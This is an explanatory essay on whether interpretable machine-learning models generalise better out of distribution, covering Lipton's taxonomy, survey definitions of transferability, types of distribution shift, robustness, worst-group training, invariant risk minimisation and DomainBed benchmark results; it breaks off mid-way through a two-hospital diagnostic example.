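# Interpretability and out-of-distribution generalisation: whether a model that transfers is more interpretable

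## What is interpretability, and why was transfer listed among its aims?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning model works or why it gives its outputs. A model generalises out of distribution if it keeps working, without retraining, in settings unlike those it learned from. Writers on interpretability usually call this transferability. Many lists of the aims of interpretability include transferability, and a few lists of what makes a model interpretable include it too, although it concerns how often a model is right rather than how well people understand it. Most of these lists draw on one workshop paper, Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), but the meaning of transferability shifted as later authors adopted the term.

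Definitions of interpretability vary. The philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe it very roughly as the degree to which we understand machine-learning algorithms or have insight into them. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, prefer a narrower definition. They criticise the field for conflating explainability, understandability and interpretability, and define interpretation as something one does to an existing explanation to get a more understandable one. Beisbart and Räz reply that computer scientists who work on interpretability want to understand a model and its behaviour, and do not normally start with an explanation they want to interpret. Neither definition mentions how well the model performs, in familiar settings or new ones.

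### Training, testing and the random split

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Lipton's paper deals with supervised learning, in which developers collect many examples that each pair an input with its correct answer, such as a CT scan with a diagnosis or an email with the label "spam". A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's answers agree closely with the correct ones. The model can then give answers for inputs that were not among the examples. Sometimes software acts on those answers directly, as when a spam filter discards every message whose score passes a threshold.

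A model might do well on its training examples only because it memorised them, so developers hold some examples back. They usually shuffle the whole collection, train on one part and test on the rest. The model's score on the held-back part is its test performance, and machine-learning researchers ordinarily call the gap between training and test performance the generalisation error. A small gap is evidence that the model learned something that holds beyond its training examples.

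This test doesn't show how far beyond the training examples a model will work. The examples are split at random, so the test examples share the peculiarities of the training examples. Both parts come from the same distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs and correct answers occur together in a given setting. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a collection of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier might learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it would score well on the held-back photographs because everything orange in those is a basketball too. A photograph of a pumpkin would expose the mistake, but the collection contains no pumpkins.

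### What people want when they ask for interpretability

Lipton complained that authors kept calling their models interpretable, though the word had "no formal technical meaning" and few of them said what they meant by it. He went through the literature to find out what people hoped to get from interpretable models, instead of beginning with a definition. The hopes were diverse and some conflicted, but Lipton found a common thread: people ask for interpretability when good test performance does not match what matters in deployment.

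The usual scores for a supervised model can be computed from just its predictions and the correct answers. If a hospital or a bank has such a score and still asks for an interpretation, it must want something that the score leaves out. For instance, a firm that automates hiring wants decisions that are productive, ethical and lawful, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a function for a computer to maximise. An online shop wants its recommendations to be good next year, when it will stock new products and its customers' tastes will have changed.

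In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can behave identically on a benchmark while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. They propose using interpretability to tell such models apart, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think many current claims about the insides of models do not meet these conditions.

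Lipton sorted the hopes under five headings: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

Trust proved nearly as hard to define as interpretability. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without being interpretable. It might instead mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, or being willing to hand over control to it. Whether people should hand over control depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. For example, if a model errs only where people also err, relying on it adds no errors.

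Lipton used "causality" for the hope that a model's learned patterns will point to causes in the world, as an association between smoking and lung cancer once did. Supervised learning finds associations that are not guaranteed to be causal, so at most it can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Informativeness covers models that advise a human decision-maker. A diagnostic model that retrieves similar past cases may help a doctor even if it does not reveal how it works. The demand for fairness arises with systems such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, where high accuracy offers little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race.

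The passage on transferability begins with the random split, which tests a model on data from the same source as its training data. People can apply their skills in unfamiliar situations, and developers already deploy models where that ability is needed. The environment may change by itself, or the model's use may change it, as would have happened with a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk because hospitals had been giving them more aggressive care. An opponent may also change the inputs on purpose. Researchers had recently found that they could make image classifiers fail by altering pictures too slightly for a person to notice, although the same classifiers did well on ordinary test images.

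Lipton's other example of manipulation is the credit score. The American scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. In its technical report, the company gives interpretability as a reason for this choice. The features include the borrower's debt ratio and number of late payments. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without changing their spending. If enough borrowers do this, the score may stop predicting who repays.

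This passage contains no argument that understanding a model makes it transfer. Its only example of a model whose makers chose it for interpretability is the credit score, which it presents as a case where transfer is in doubt. The passage does establish that test performance on a random split does not measure how well a model will do elsewhere. Anyone who cares about that needs other evidence, which they might find by examining how the model works.

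### What makes a model interpretable

After asking what people want interpretability for, Lipton asked which features of a model, or which techniques applied to it, are supposed to make it interpretable. The answers fall into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the model works, and Lipton distinguished three levels of it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's outputs produced after training.

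The strictest level of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A short decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is simulatable, but a tree with thousands of branches may not be, even though each prediction uses only one path through it. Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

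Decomposability is a less demanding requirement, under which each input, parameter and step must have an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might collect "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned against relying too much on such meanings, because the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

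Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset. Nobody could offer a comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, saliency maps highlighting the pixels that most influence an output, simple models that imitate a complex one near a single input, and lists of similar training cases. Their advantage is that they work on black-box models, whose workings people cannot follow even with access to all the parameters. They can also mislead. A developer who tunes explanations to please users may produce plausible ones that misdescribe what the model does.

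Transferability is not on this list. Algorithmic transparency comes closest, because Lipton says that it may give some confidence about systems that must retrain on new data. But it guarantees only that the training procedure will find the best fit to whatever data it receives, not that a model fitted to one hospital's patients will be right about another's. Checking whether a model transfers also requires data from the new setting or assumptions about it, whereas a person can check whether a model is simulatable by working through its calculations by hand.

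### How later surveys changed the item

The literature grew quickly after 2016, and surveys had hundreds of papers to organise. Several borrowed Lipton's five headings and defined each in a line or two. Their definitions of transferability disagree even on what is supposed to transfer.

Some authors treat transferability as a property of the model itself. The clearest case is *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022), a survey from the insurance industry. It lists Lipton's five aims in a section called "The criteria of an interpretable model" and defines transferability as a model's ability to adapt to slightly different situations. Read literally, the heading makes transferability a test of whether a model is interpretable, rather than a reason for wanting interpretability. The rest of the survey gives this reading little support. The two definitions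 of interpretability it adopts concern how well a person can understand the cause of a decision or predict the model's result, and neither mentions new situations. A few paragraphs later, it describes interpretable models by their sparsity (few non-zero parameters), simulatability and modularity, without mentioning transfer. Even the entry on transferability calls it a desired property "in the search for interpretability", which is close to what Lipton meant.

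In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) list nine goals that authors pursue through explainability. They expect explainable models to be transferable, but add that "not every transferable model should be considered as explainable". In their account, an explanation may aid transfer by helping people find the boundaries within which a model works.

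By their count, transferability is the second most common goal in the literature, after informativeness. Their table lists about fifty works that pursue it, compared with nine for trustworthiness and seven for causality. These figures are weaker evidence that researchers care about new settings than they may appear, because the category is loose. It includes any paper that seeks explanations in order to reuse a model or improve its performance, and a developer can improve performance without leaving the original distribution.

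Braham, Ruddock and Hardin (2025), in *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research*, extend the term to transfer learning. In their example, a researcher takes a model that finds defects in steel and adapts it to titanium with some adjustments and a little further training. Success at this does not show that the original model would have worked on titanium unchanged. They also suggest running the same explanation method on the old and the new data to see whether the explanations agree, a check that applies whether or not the model has been adapted.

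Other surveys treat transfer and interpretability as separate properties. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) sorts a long list of proposed aims and groups transferability with fairness and privacy as standards that constrain models, rather than as qualities of a good interpretation. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (2025) has separate entries for generalisability, which concerns performance on unseen data, and interpretability, which concerns whether people can express a model's reasoning in terms they understand.

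Other authors take transferability to concern what a person knows about the model. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, say transferability matters because decision-makers will put a model in charge only when they know that it generalises well, or know in which contexts it does. Beisbart and Räz similarly read Lipton's item as the goal of checking whether a model can move to a different range of applications.

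*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, follows Langer and colleagues in distinguishing between whether a system has a desired property and whether a stakeholder can tell if it does. An explanation can give the stakeholder that knowledge without changing the system. For example, an engineer who learns that a classifier relies on the colour orange now knows that it will fail on pumpkins, but this knowledge doesn't improve the classifier's performance on them.

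Researchers have a similar hope for language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, describes interpretability as a possible "test set for safety", a way to tell whether models that appear safe in training will be safe in deployment. For this to work, the study adds, the analysis must itself hold outside the distribution on which researchers carried it out.

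Other definitions do not require the model itself to be applied to a new problem. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes transferability as a user's ability to reuse an understanding of the model's inner relations in another problem. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had also included this idea in their entry. For example, a chemist might learn from a model which features of a molecule matter, then apply that lesson to a new class of compounds without running the model again.

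Some papers attribute transferability to a method rather than to the user's knowledge. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of some 350 articles, cite Lipton but define transferability as the capacity of "a method" to carry prior knowledge into unfamiliar situations. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, explicitly grade interpretation methods. The fourth of their five tiers of evidence, "Scope Transferability", covers whether a method has been shown to work on dozens of varied tasks and on artificial problems where the truth is known. A method could pass that test by accurately explaining models that fail in every new setting.

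Transferability keeps turning up in surveys, but this is weak evidence for any particular link between how understandable a model is and how well it works elsewhere, because the term often refers to different things. When it does refer to the model's own performance in new settings, the surveys usually state the link in a sentence and don't elaborate.

### Four things "requirement" can mean

Someone who says that transferability is a requirement of interpretability could be making any of four claims.

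- Transfer is a reason for wanting interpretability. People who need a model to work in new settings try to understand it, because they expect understanding to help them judge or improve how it will do there.
- Transfer is necessary for interpretability. Every interpretable model transfers, so a model that fails in the new setting was never interpretable.
- Transfer is sufficient for interpretability. Every model that transfers is interpretable.
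- The two tend to occur together. Interpretable models transfer more often than opaque ones, with exceptions in both directions.

Lipton's paper supports only the claim about reasons. The heading in the insurance survey suggests that transfer is necessary for interpretability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come close to that claim when they say explainable models should transfer, though "should" could mean only that they tend to. They explicitly reject the claim that transfer is sufficient. The philosopher Maya Krishnan would question even the claim about reasons, since she holds that people can pursue such goals without invoking interpretability.

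The claims differ in what would refute them. Take some population of models, and let *I* stand for "the model is interpretable" and *T* for "the model transfers". Necessity means that *I* implies *T*, so a single interpretable model that fails to transfer refutes it. Sufficiency means that *T* implies *I*, and one opaque model that transfers is enough to sink it. The claim of a tendency is statistical:

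P(*T* | *I*) > P(*T* | not *I*)

This means that the share of models that transfer is higher among interpretable models than among the rest. Testing this requires comparing many models, preferably ones trained on the same data for the same task, because otherwise the interpretable models might do better only because people had used them on easier problems. The claim about reasons is compatible with any correlation between interpretability (*I*) and transfer (*T*). It would be undermined if people who inspected models were no better at predicting or fixing failures than people who had only the test scores.

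"Transferable" and "interpretable" can each mean more than one thing. A model may transfer to one new hospital and fail in the next, and it may be decomposable without being simulatable. Lipton asked anyone making a claim about interpretability to give a specific definition. Anyone linking interpretability to transfer must also specify the new setting and how large a drop in performance still counts as success.

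## What does it mean for a model to generalise out of distribution?

A model generalises out of distribution if it performs well, without retraining, on data from a distribution other than the one it was trained on.

### What can change between training and use

Let P(X, Y) be the training distribution, where X is the input and Y the correct answer, and let Q(X, Y) be the distribution the model meets in deployment. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected loss of a model *f* under P, also called its risk, is

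R(*f*; P) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

and R(*f*; Q) is the same average with Q in place of P. Testing on a random split estimates R(*f*; P). Out-of-distribution generalisation concerns R(*f*; Q), and developers often have no data from Q when they train.

A joint distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y | X) or as P(Y)P(X | Y). The standard names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes.

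- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. A clinic starts seeing older patients, but a given scan still points to the same diagnosis.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. In an epidemic more patients have the disease, but the disease looks the same on a scan.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now has a different answer, or the same answers with different probabilities.

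*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies concept shift, which it calls posterior drift. One of its examples is a sentence that some annotators label offensive and others do not. A classifier that sees only the sentence must disagree with one group, and more training can't fix that. It also needs information about whose judgement it is predicting. This problem does not arise under covariate shift, because a single rule can be the best one for both the training and test data.

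Real shifts are often mixtures. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) describe a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated, and a dry cough or loss of smell was less common among infected people. They present this as a label shift, but it is not purely one by the definitions above, because P(X | Y) changed.

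Two other kinds of shift are named for their causes. In an adversarial shift, someone alters the inputs to cause errors, for example by adding invisible noise to pictures of moles so that a classifier labels them malignant. A model-induced shift results from using the model, as when borrowers learn to game a credit score. Freiesleben and Grote also imagine a hospital that uses a COVID-19 model for triage. High-risk patients and people who distrust algorithms may stay away, so the remaining patients differ from the population the model was trained on. Retraining on the new population can cause another shift. A stable state, in which the model is accurate and its predictions cause no further shift, exists only under demanding conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points to a similar loop in conversations with language models, where the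 data a model receives depend on its own behaviour.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, classify shifts by what happens to the features that should not matter. They assume that the correct answer depends on certain features of the input, and that this dependence is the same in both settings. An aeroplane is still an aeroplane whatever its colour, and whether it is parked or flying. Let *z* stand for the remaining features, such as colour, and let *p* and *q* be the probability functions in training and in testing. Some values of *z* occur in only one of the two settings, and these produce diversity shift:

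Diversity shift = ½ ∫ |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*, over values of *z* found in only one setting

Other values occur in both settings but go with different answers in each. These produce correlation shift:

Correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(*p*(*z*)*q*(*z*)) Σ |*p*(*y* | *z*) − *q*(*y* | *z*)| d*z*, over values of *z* found in both

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either setting.

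Suppose handwritten digits fall into two classes, and half are red and half green. In training, each colour goes with its own class 90% of the time, and in testing only 10%. For each colour, the probability of each class changes by 0.8, so the inner sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The square root is ½, so each colour contributes ½ × 1.6 = 0.8, and the correlation shift is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. If the test digits are all blue instead, training and testing share no colours, and the diversity shift is ½ × (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.

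Nobody has a list of the irrelevant features in real photographs, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which setting each example came from, and compute the two quantities from the features it learns. In most of the datasets they measured, almost all of the shift was of one kind. They also compared ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with ImageNet-V2, a second version that looks almost the same to people. Networks do worse on the second version, and they estimated a noticeable correlation shift between the two.

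The pumpkin that a classifier labels as a basketball is a case of correlation shift, because orange objects occur in both settings and only their labels differ. In a diversity shift, the model receives inputs from a region where it had no training examples. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and uses it to test an interpretable additive model.

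### Robust to what, and by how much?

People often call a model "robust" if it copes with a shift. Freiesleben and Grote argue that the word needs several more pieces before it has a definite meaning. In their definition, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if

d(T, T | do(M = *m*)) ≤ α for every *m* in D

The target is whatever should stay stable. This is usually the model's performance in deployment, but it can also be its individual predictions or the explanations that accompany them. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the deployment distribution or the type of X-ray machine. The notation do(M = *m*), which comes from research on causation, means setting M to the value *m* rather than just observing that value. Nobody has to make the change, as long as the target would stay stable if they did. The function d measures how far the target moves.

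The domain is the set of changes under consideration. A claim of robustness means very little without one, because every model performs worse on some distributions and is unaffected by some trivial changes. The tolerance is the largest acceptable movement in the target, and any model counts as robust if the tolerance is wide enough. The right tolerance depends on the use. A model that supports clinical decisions needs a tighter one than a model that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A model is not robust over the domain if even a single *m* in it pushes the target beyond the tolerance, however unlikely that *m* is.

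Freiesleben and Grote prefer the notion of robustness to "out-of-distribution generalisation", which in their view lacks success conditions. People who use the latter phrase often do not say which distribution they mean, how large a drop in performance they would accept, or whether the model must first do well on familiar data. The complaint is fair, but writers can meet it by specifying these things. Even then, the two notions differ, because robustness in Freiesleben and Grote's sense is relative to how the model performed before the change, while out-of-distribution generalisation, as defined here, requires good performance after it.

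### A small drop and a high score

A diagnostic model might be right for 95% of younger patients and 75% of older ones. Its developers test it at a hospital where 80% of the patients are younger, so its accuracy there is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91%. At a second hospital, only 20% are younger, and its accuracy is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 75 = 79%. The 12-point drop comes entirely from the different mix of patients, because the model's accuracy within each age group is the same at both hospitals.

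If *s* is the fraction of older patients, accuracy is 95 − 20*s*, so the drop from 91% is 20*s* − 4 points. A hospital network that tolerates a loss of 5 points can use the model wherever at most 45% of patients are older. Over a domain that includes the second hospital, the model's accuracy is robust with a tolerance of 12 points but not 5.

Another model scores 70% at the first hospital and 68% at the second. It loses only 2 points, so by the size of the drop it is much more robust than the first model. But at the second hospital it gets 32 patients in every 100 wrong, compared with 21 for the first model. The first model is therefore the better choice for that hospital, even though its score drops more.

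*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* by Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) describes an extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. This classifier is perfectly robust, because no change in the inputs can change its output. The paper proposes a measure of robustness that reflects this and does not use the correct answers. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is the model's predictions. If the target is accuracy, even a constant classifier is vulnerable. For example, one that declares everybody healthy is right 95% of the time where 5% of people are ill, but 70% of the time where 30% are.

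An interpretable model may lose less accuracy than a black-box model under a distribution shift and still be less accurate in the new setting. Readers cannot tell whether this is the case if a report gives only the drop in accuracy.

### Training for the worst group

Researchers usually train a model to minimise its average loss over the training examples. They call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), but we will call it "plain training". Its weakness is that a model can do well on average and still do poorly on some groups. In the hospital example, the average is 91%, but the figure for older patients is 75%.

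Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train on the worst group's loss instead. They divide the training data into groups with distributions P₁, …, Pₘ and minimise

max { R(*f*; P₁), …, R(*f*; Pₘ) }

The expected loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the worst-group loss is low, the expected loss therefore stays low however the mix changes. In the hospital example, accuracy can't fall below 75% whatever the mix of patients' ages, provided the model's accuracy within each age group doesn't change. The bound does not cover groups missing from the list.

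In one of their tests, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. Plain training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

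Changing the objective was not enough. Large networks can fit every training example, which drives the loss almost to zero in every group and leaves the worst-group objective with nothing to improve. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameters so that the networks could no longer fit every example. With this penalty, worst-group training reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group of birds and 86.7% on the worst group of faces, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for plain training. Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point on the birds and fell by about two on the faces.

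The method requires someone to name the groups before training, so somebody must already suspect that the background matters. A method's success on one dataset is also a poor guide to its success on others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods by their worst-group accuracy and found only a mild correlation between results on the birds and results on the faces. The correlation between results on the birds and results on another collection, NICO++, was negative.

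### Training for what stays the same

Worst-group training helps if the training data contain some examples that break the misleading pattern. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, aim at settings that the training data do not cover. They define out-of-distribution risk as the largest risk over all environments in which the model might have to work, including ones that nobody has observed:

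R(*f*; OOD) = max over all environments *e* of R(*f*; Pₑ)

Arjovsky and colleagues open with the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by green pastures and camels by sand, and then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies by country, while the link between cows and their shape does not. Mixing the two sets of photographs would hide this difference, so the researchers keep them apart as separate environments and look for patterns that are equally strong in all of them.

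A small numerical example shows what is at stake. A quantity X₁ causes Y, which in turn causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance σ². The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, with training environments where σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best linear predictor in each environment relies almost entirely on X₂, giving it a weight of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Its mean squared error is below 1 in both, compared with 10 and 20 for a predictor that uses only X₁. But if something other than Y sets X₂ in a new environment, such as a sensor stuck at a huge value, the predictor that relies on X₂ can be wrong by any amount. The best linear predictor that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in every environment.

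Minimising the worst loss among the training environments does not solve this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it amounts to minimising some weighted average of those losses, and in this example every such average favours X₂.

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits the model into two parts. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a predictor *w* turns the features into an answer. Training then solves

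minimise R(*w*∘Φ; P₁) + … + R(*w*∘Φ; Pₘ) over Φ and *w*,
where *w* must be the best predictor on top of Φ in every training environment

The second line excludes X₂. The best weight on X₂ differs between the environments, so no single *w* is optimal in both if Φ passes X₂ along. If Φ passes along only X₁, one *w* is optimal everywhere. Dropping X₂ greatly reduces accuracy on familiar data, so it helps only if X₂ becomes unreliable.

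Solving this exactly is difficult, because checking the condition requires a separate optimisation in each environment. The practical version fixes *w* at 1 and replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise the sum over environments of R(Φ; Pₑ) + λ · ‖∇R(*w*·Φ; Pₑ)‖²

Here ∇ is the slope of the loss with respect to *w*, taken at *w* = 1. If the slope is zero, scaling the predictions up or down slightly would not lower the loss in that environment. λ determines how much accuracy to give up for invariance.

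The training objectives of worst-group training and IRM don't include a term for how well people understand the resulting model. In IRM, the representation Φ can be a deep neural network whose features nobody can name.

### How plain training held up

By 2020 researchers had proposed many specialised methods and reported that most of them beat plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four people who had introduced IRM, tested this claim in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built a test suite called DomainBed from seven image collections, each divided into several domains. One collection, PACS, contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. They used each method to train a model on three of these styles, then tested it on the fourth.

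They trained 45,900 networks using nine algorithms, including worst-group training and IRM. With a modern network and careful tuning, plain training performed as well as the best of the others. It scored 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with 84.5% and 65.5% for the best earlier results they cite. In the later version that Zhu and colleagues quote, no algorithm in the suite beat plain training by more than 1%.

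Tuning may account for some of the earlier gains. Developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate by checking performance on held-back data, but here they are not supposed to have data from the test domain. Some earlier papers did not include their selection method, so their settings may have been chosen using the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

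Another explanation is that methods suit particular shifts. Ye and colleagues found that no algorithm consistently beat plain training on both diversity shift and correlation shift. On coloured digits, where the link between colour and class reverses, IRM scored 60.2% and plain training 29.9%. On a modified set of celebrity faces, which also has a correlation shift, IRM scored 85.4% and plain training 87.2%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that, on medical data, specialised methods helped significantly only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than plain training on data without that correlation.

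Zhu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. In the usual image collections, a single classifier can be right in every domain because a dog is labelled "dog" in both photographs and cartoons, so a model loses nothing by ignoring the domain. Under concept shift, where the correct label for the same input can differ between domains, plain training on pooled data is provably worse than a method that also receives information about the domain. This proven advantage does not extend to methods that look for invariant features but receive only the input.

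Plain training is no longer the best method on these benchmarks. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes combining many trained models, by averaging their parameters or pooling their predictions, as generally better, though it means training several models. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), plain training scores 83.8% on PACS and IRM 81.1%, while SAGM, which seeks solutions whose loss changes little when the parameters change slightly, reaches 86.4%. *ERM++* (2023) also obtained better results from plain training by refining the procedure.

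Methods that look for causes or invariances have a weaker record. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a causal method that led its competitors by about 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed collections when the pretrained part of the network was frozen. The advantage disappeared when the whole network was trainable. On the PACS photographs, the causal method scored 95.0%, plain training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

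### What is outside the training data of a model trained on the web?

Sketches count as a new domain in PACS because the model did not see any in the last stage of training. But many current models are first pretrained on a very large, general collection of images, and hundreds of millions of web images include plenty of sketches. A model that scores well on sketches may therefore have generalised to a new style, or it may only have learned that style during pretraining.

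One response is to test models on image distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to those trained on web-scale data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six kinds for *LAION-C*. Many models found the distortions hard, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. On earlier tests, people had outperformed models.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) divided the test images in five DomainBed collections by how well pretraining already covered them. They used an open version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions by turning each into a list of numbers. Before any further training, they scored every test image by how closely its numbers matched those of its correct label. They discarded images with very low scores, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high scores,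 which often contained the label as written text. They split the rest at a score of 0.21, a threshold they call somewhat subjective. Average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | Well covered by pretraining | Poorly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain training | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
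| Reference model also trained on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood and MIRO keep the model close to its pretrained state while it learns the new task, and MPA averages the model's parameters during training. Each does far better than plain training, which lowered accuracy on the well-covered images, probably by making the model lose some of what it learned in pretraining. The best methods still score about 27 points lower on poorly covered images than on well-covered ones. Part of this gap arises because the poorly covered images are harder, since the reference model also scores 15 points lower on them. But difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, because the best methods trail the reference model by 6 points on well-covered images and by almost 19 on poorly covered ones.

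The split is somewhat circular. The score measures how closely the pretrained model matches an image to its correct label, which is close to measuring whether the model already classifies the image correctly. It is therefore unsurprising that the score predicts later accuracy. Teterwak and colleagues also measured how much each test image resembled its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data, but this predicted accuracy only weakly. So "outside" in their study means poorly learned, and an image can be poorly learned even when the pretraining data included similar ones.

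*OODBench*, a 2026 benchmark for models that handle both images and text, shows another complication. One model scored 85.2% on familiar data, but 47.9% and 40.2% on two sets selected as out of distribution. Guessing would score 50%. A model that does worse than guessing is probably being misled by something in the pictures, because unfamiliarity alone would not push its score below chance.

The boundary is even harder to draw for language models, because companies often do not disclose the text they train on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple synthetic stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then testing it on stories with typos. The typos should therefore be new to the model, but this method cannot be applied to a model that someone else has already trained on web text.

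Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that a single training distribution P is too coarse for foundation models. Training has several stages, each with its own data: pretraining on a broad collection, fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses, and further training on people's preferences. They call an input out of distribution with respect to one stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. For example, a coding request in an odd format might resemble the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data. A model that fails on it probably has the knowledge but has trouble following the instruction. Specifying the stage makes the question of whether an input is out of distribution more precise, but often no easier to answer, because outsiders may have only a partial description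 of the pretraining data, or none.

### How this differs from transfer learning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish several setups by what data developers have from the new setting during training. In domain generalisation, which DomainBed tests, they have none. In domain adaptation, they have inputs without the correct answers, such as scans from the new hospital that no doctor has read. In transfer learning, they have inputs with answers and use them to train the model further.

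Successful transfer learning shows only that the earlier training was a useful starting point, as with the steel-defect model adapted to titanium. The original model may have been retrained because it failed in the new setting. Many experiments involve both transfer learning and out-of-distribution generalisation. For example, fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network on labelled paintings, cartoons and photographs is transfer learning, and testing it on sketches without further training measures out-of-distribution generalisation.

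Wang and colleagues point out that no adjustment of a model's parameters can supply a fact that appears neither in its training data nor in its inputs. Without retraining, a model with a search tool can still answer a question about a medical guideline published last week. Whether this counts as out-of-distribution generalisation depends on whether the tool is part of the system under test. If it is, understanding the system requires understanding both what it retrieves and what the model computes.

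## Does either property guarantee the other?

Neither property guarantees the other. A model that people fully understand can still fail in a new setting, and a model that nobody can follow may work well there. An invented example with two hospitals refutes both guarantees. A real project on pneumonia patients shows how a readable rule can become dangerous when people use it for a new purpose.

### Four models for one diagnosis

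Suppose a developer wants a model that predicts from a patient's record whether the patient has a certain disease. Two yes-or-no entries are useful. Cue A is a blood marker that agrees with the correct diagnosis for 80% of patients at every hospital. Cue B is a code for the ward that admitted the patient. At the hospital that supplied the training data, doctors send suspected cases to one ward, so the code agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of patients. A new hospital uses the same code for a different ward, so it agrees for only 10% of patients there.

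The simplest models use one cue each. The rule "follow A" is right for 80% of patients at both hospitals. The rule "follow B" is right for 95% of patients at the training hospital and 10% at the new hospital. Both rules are simulatable, Lipton's strictest level of transparency, because anyone can apply them in their head. A developer who tests only on a random split of the training hospital's records will choose "follow B".

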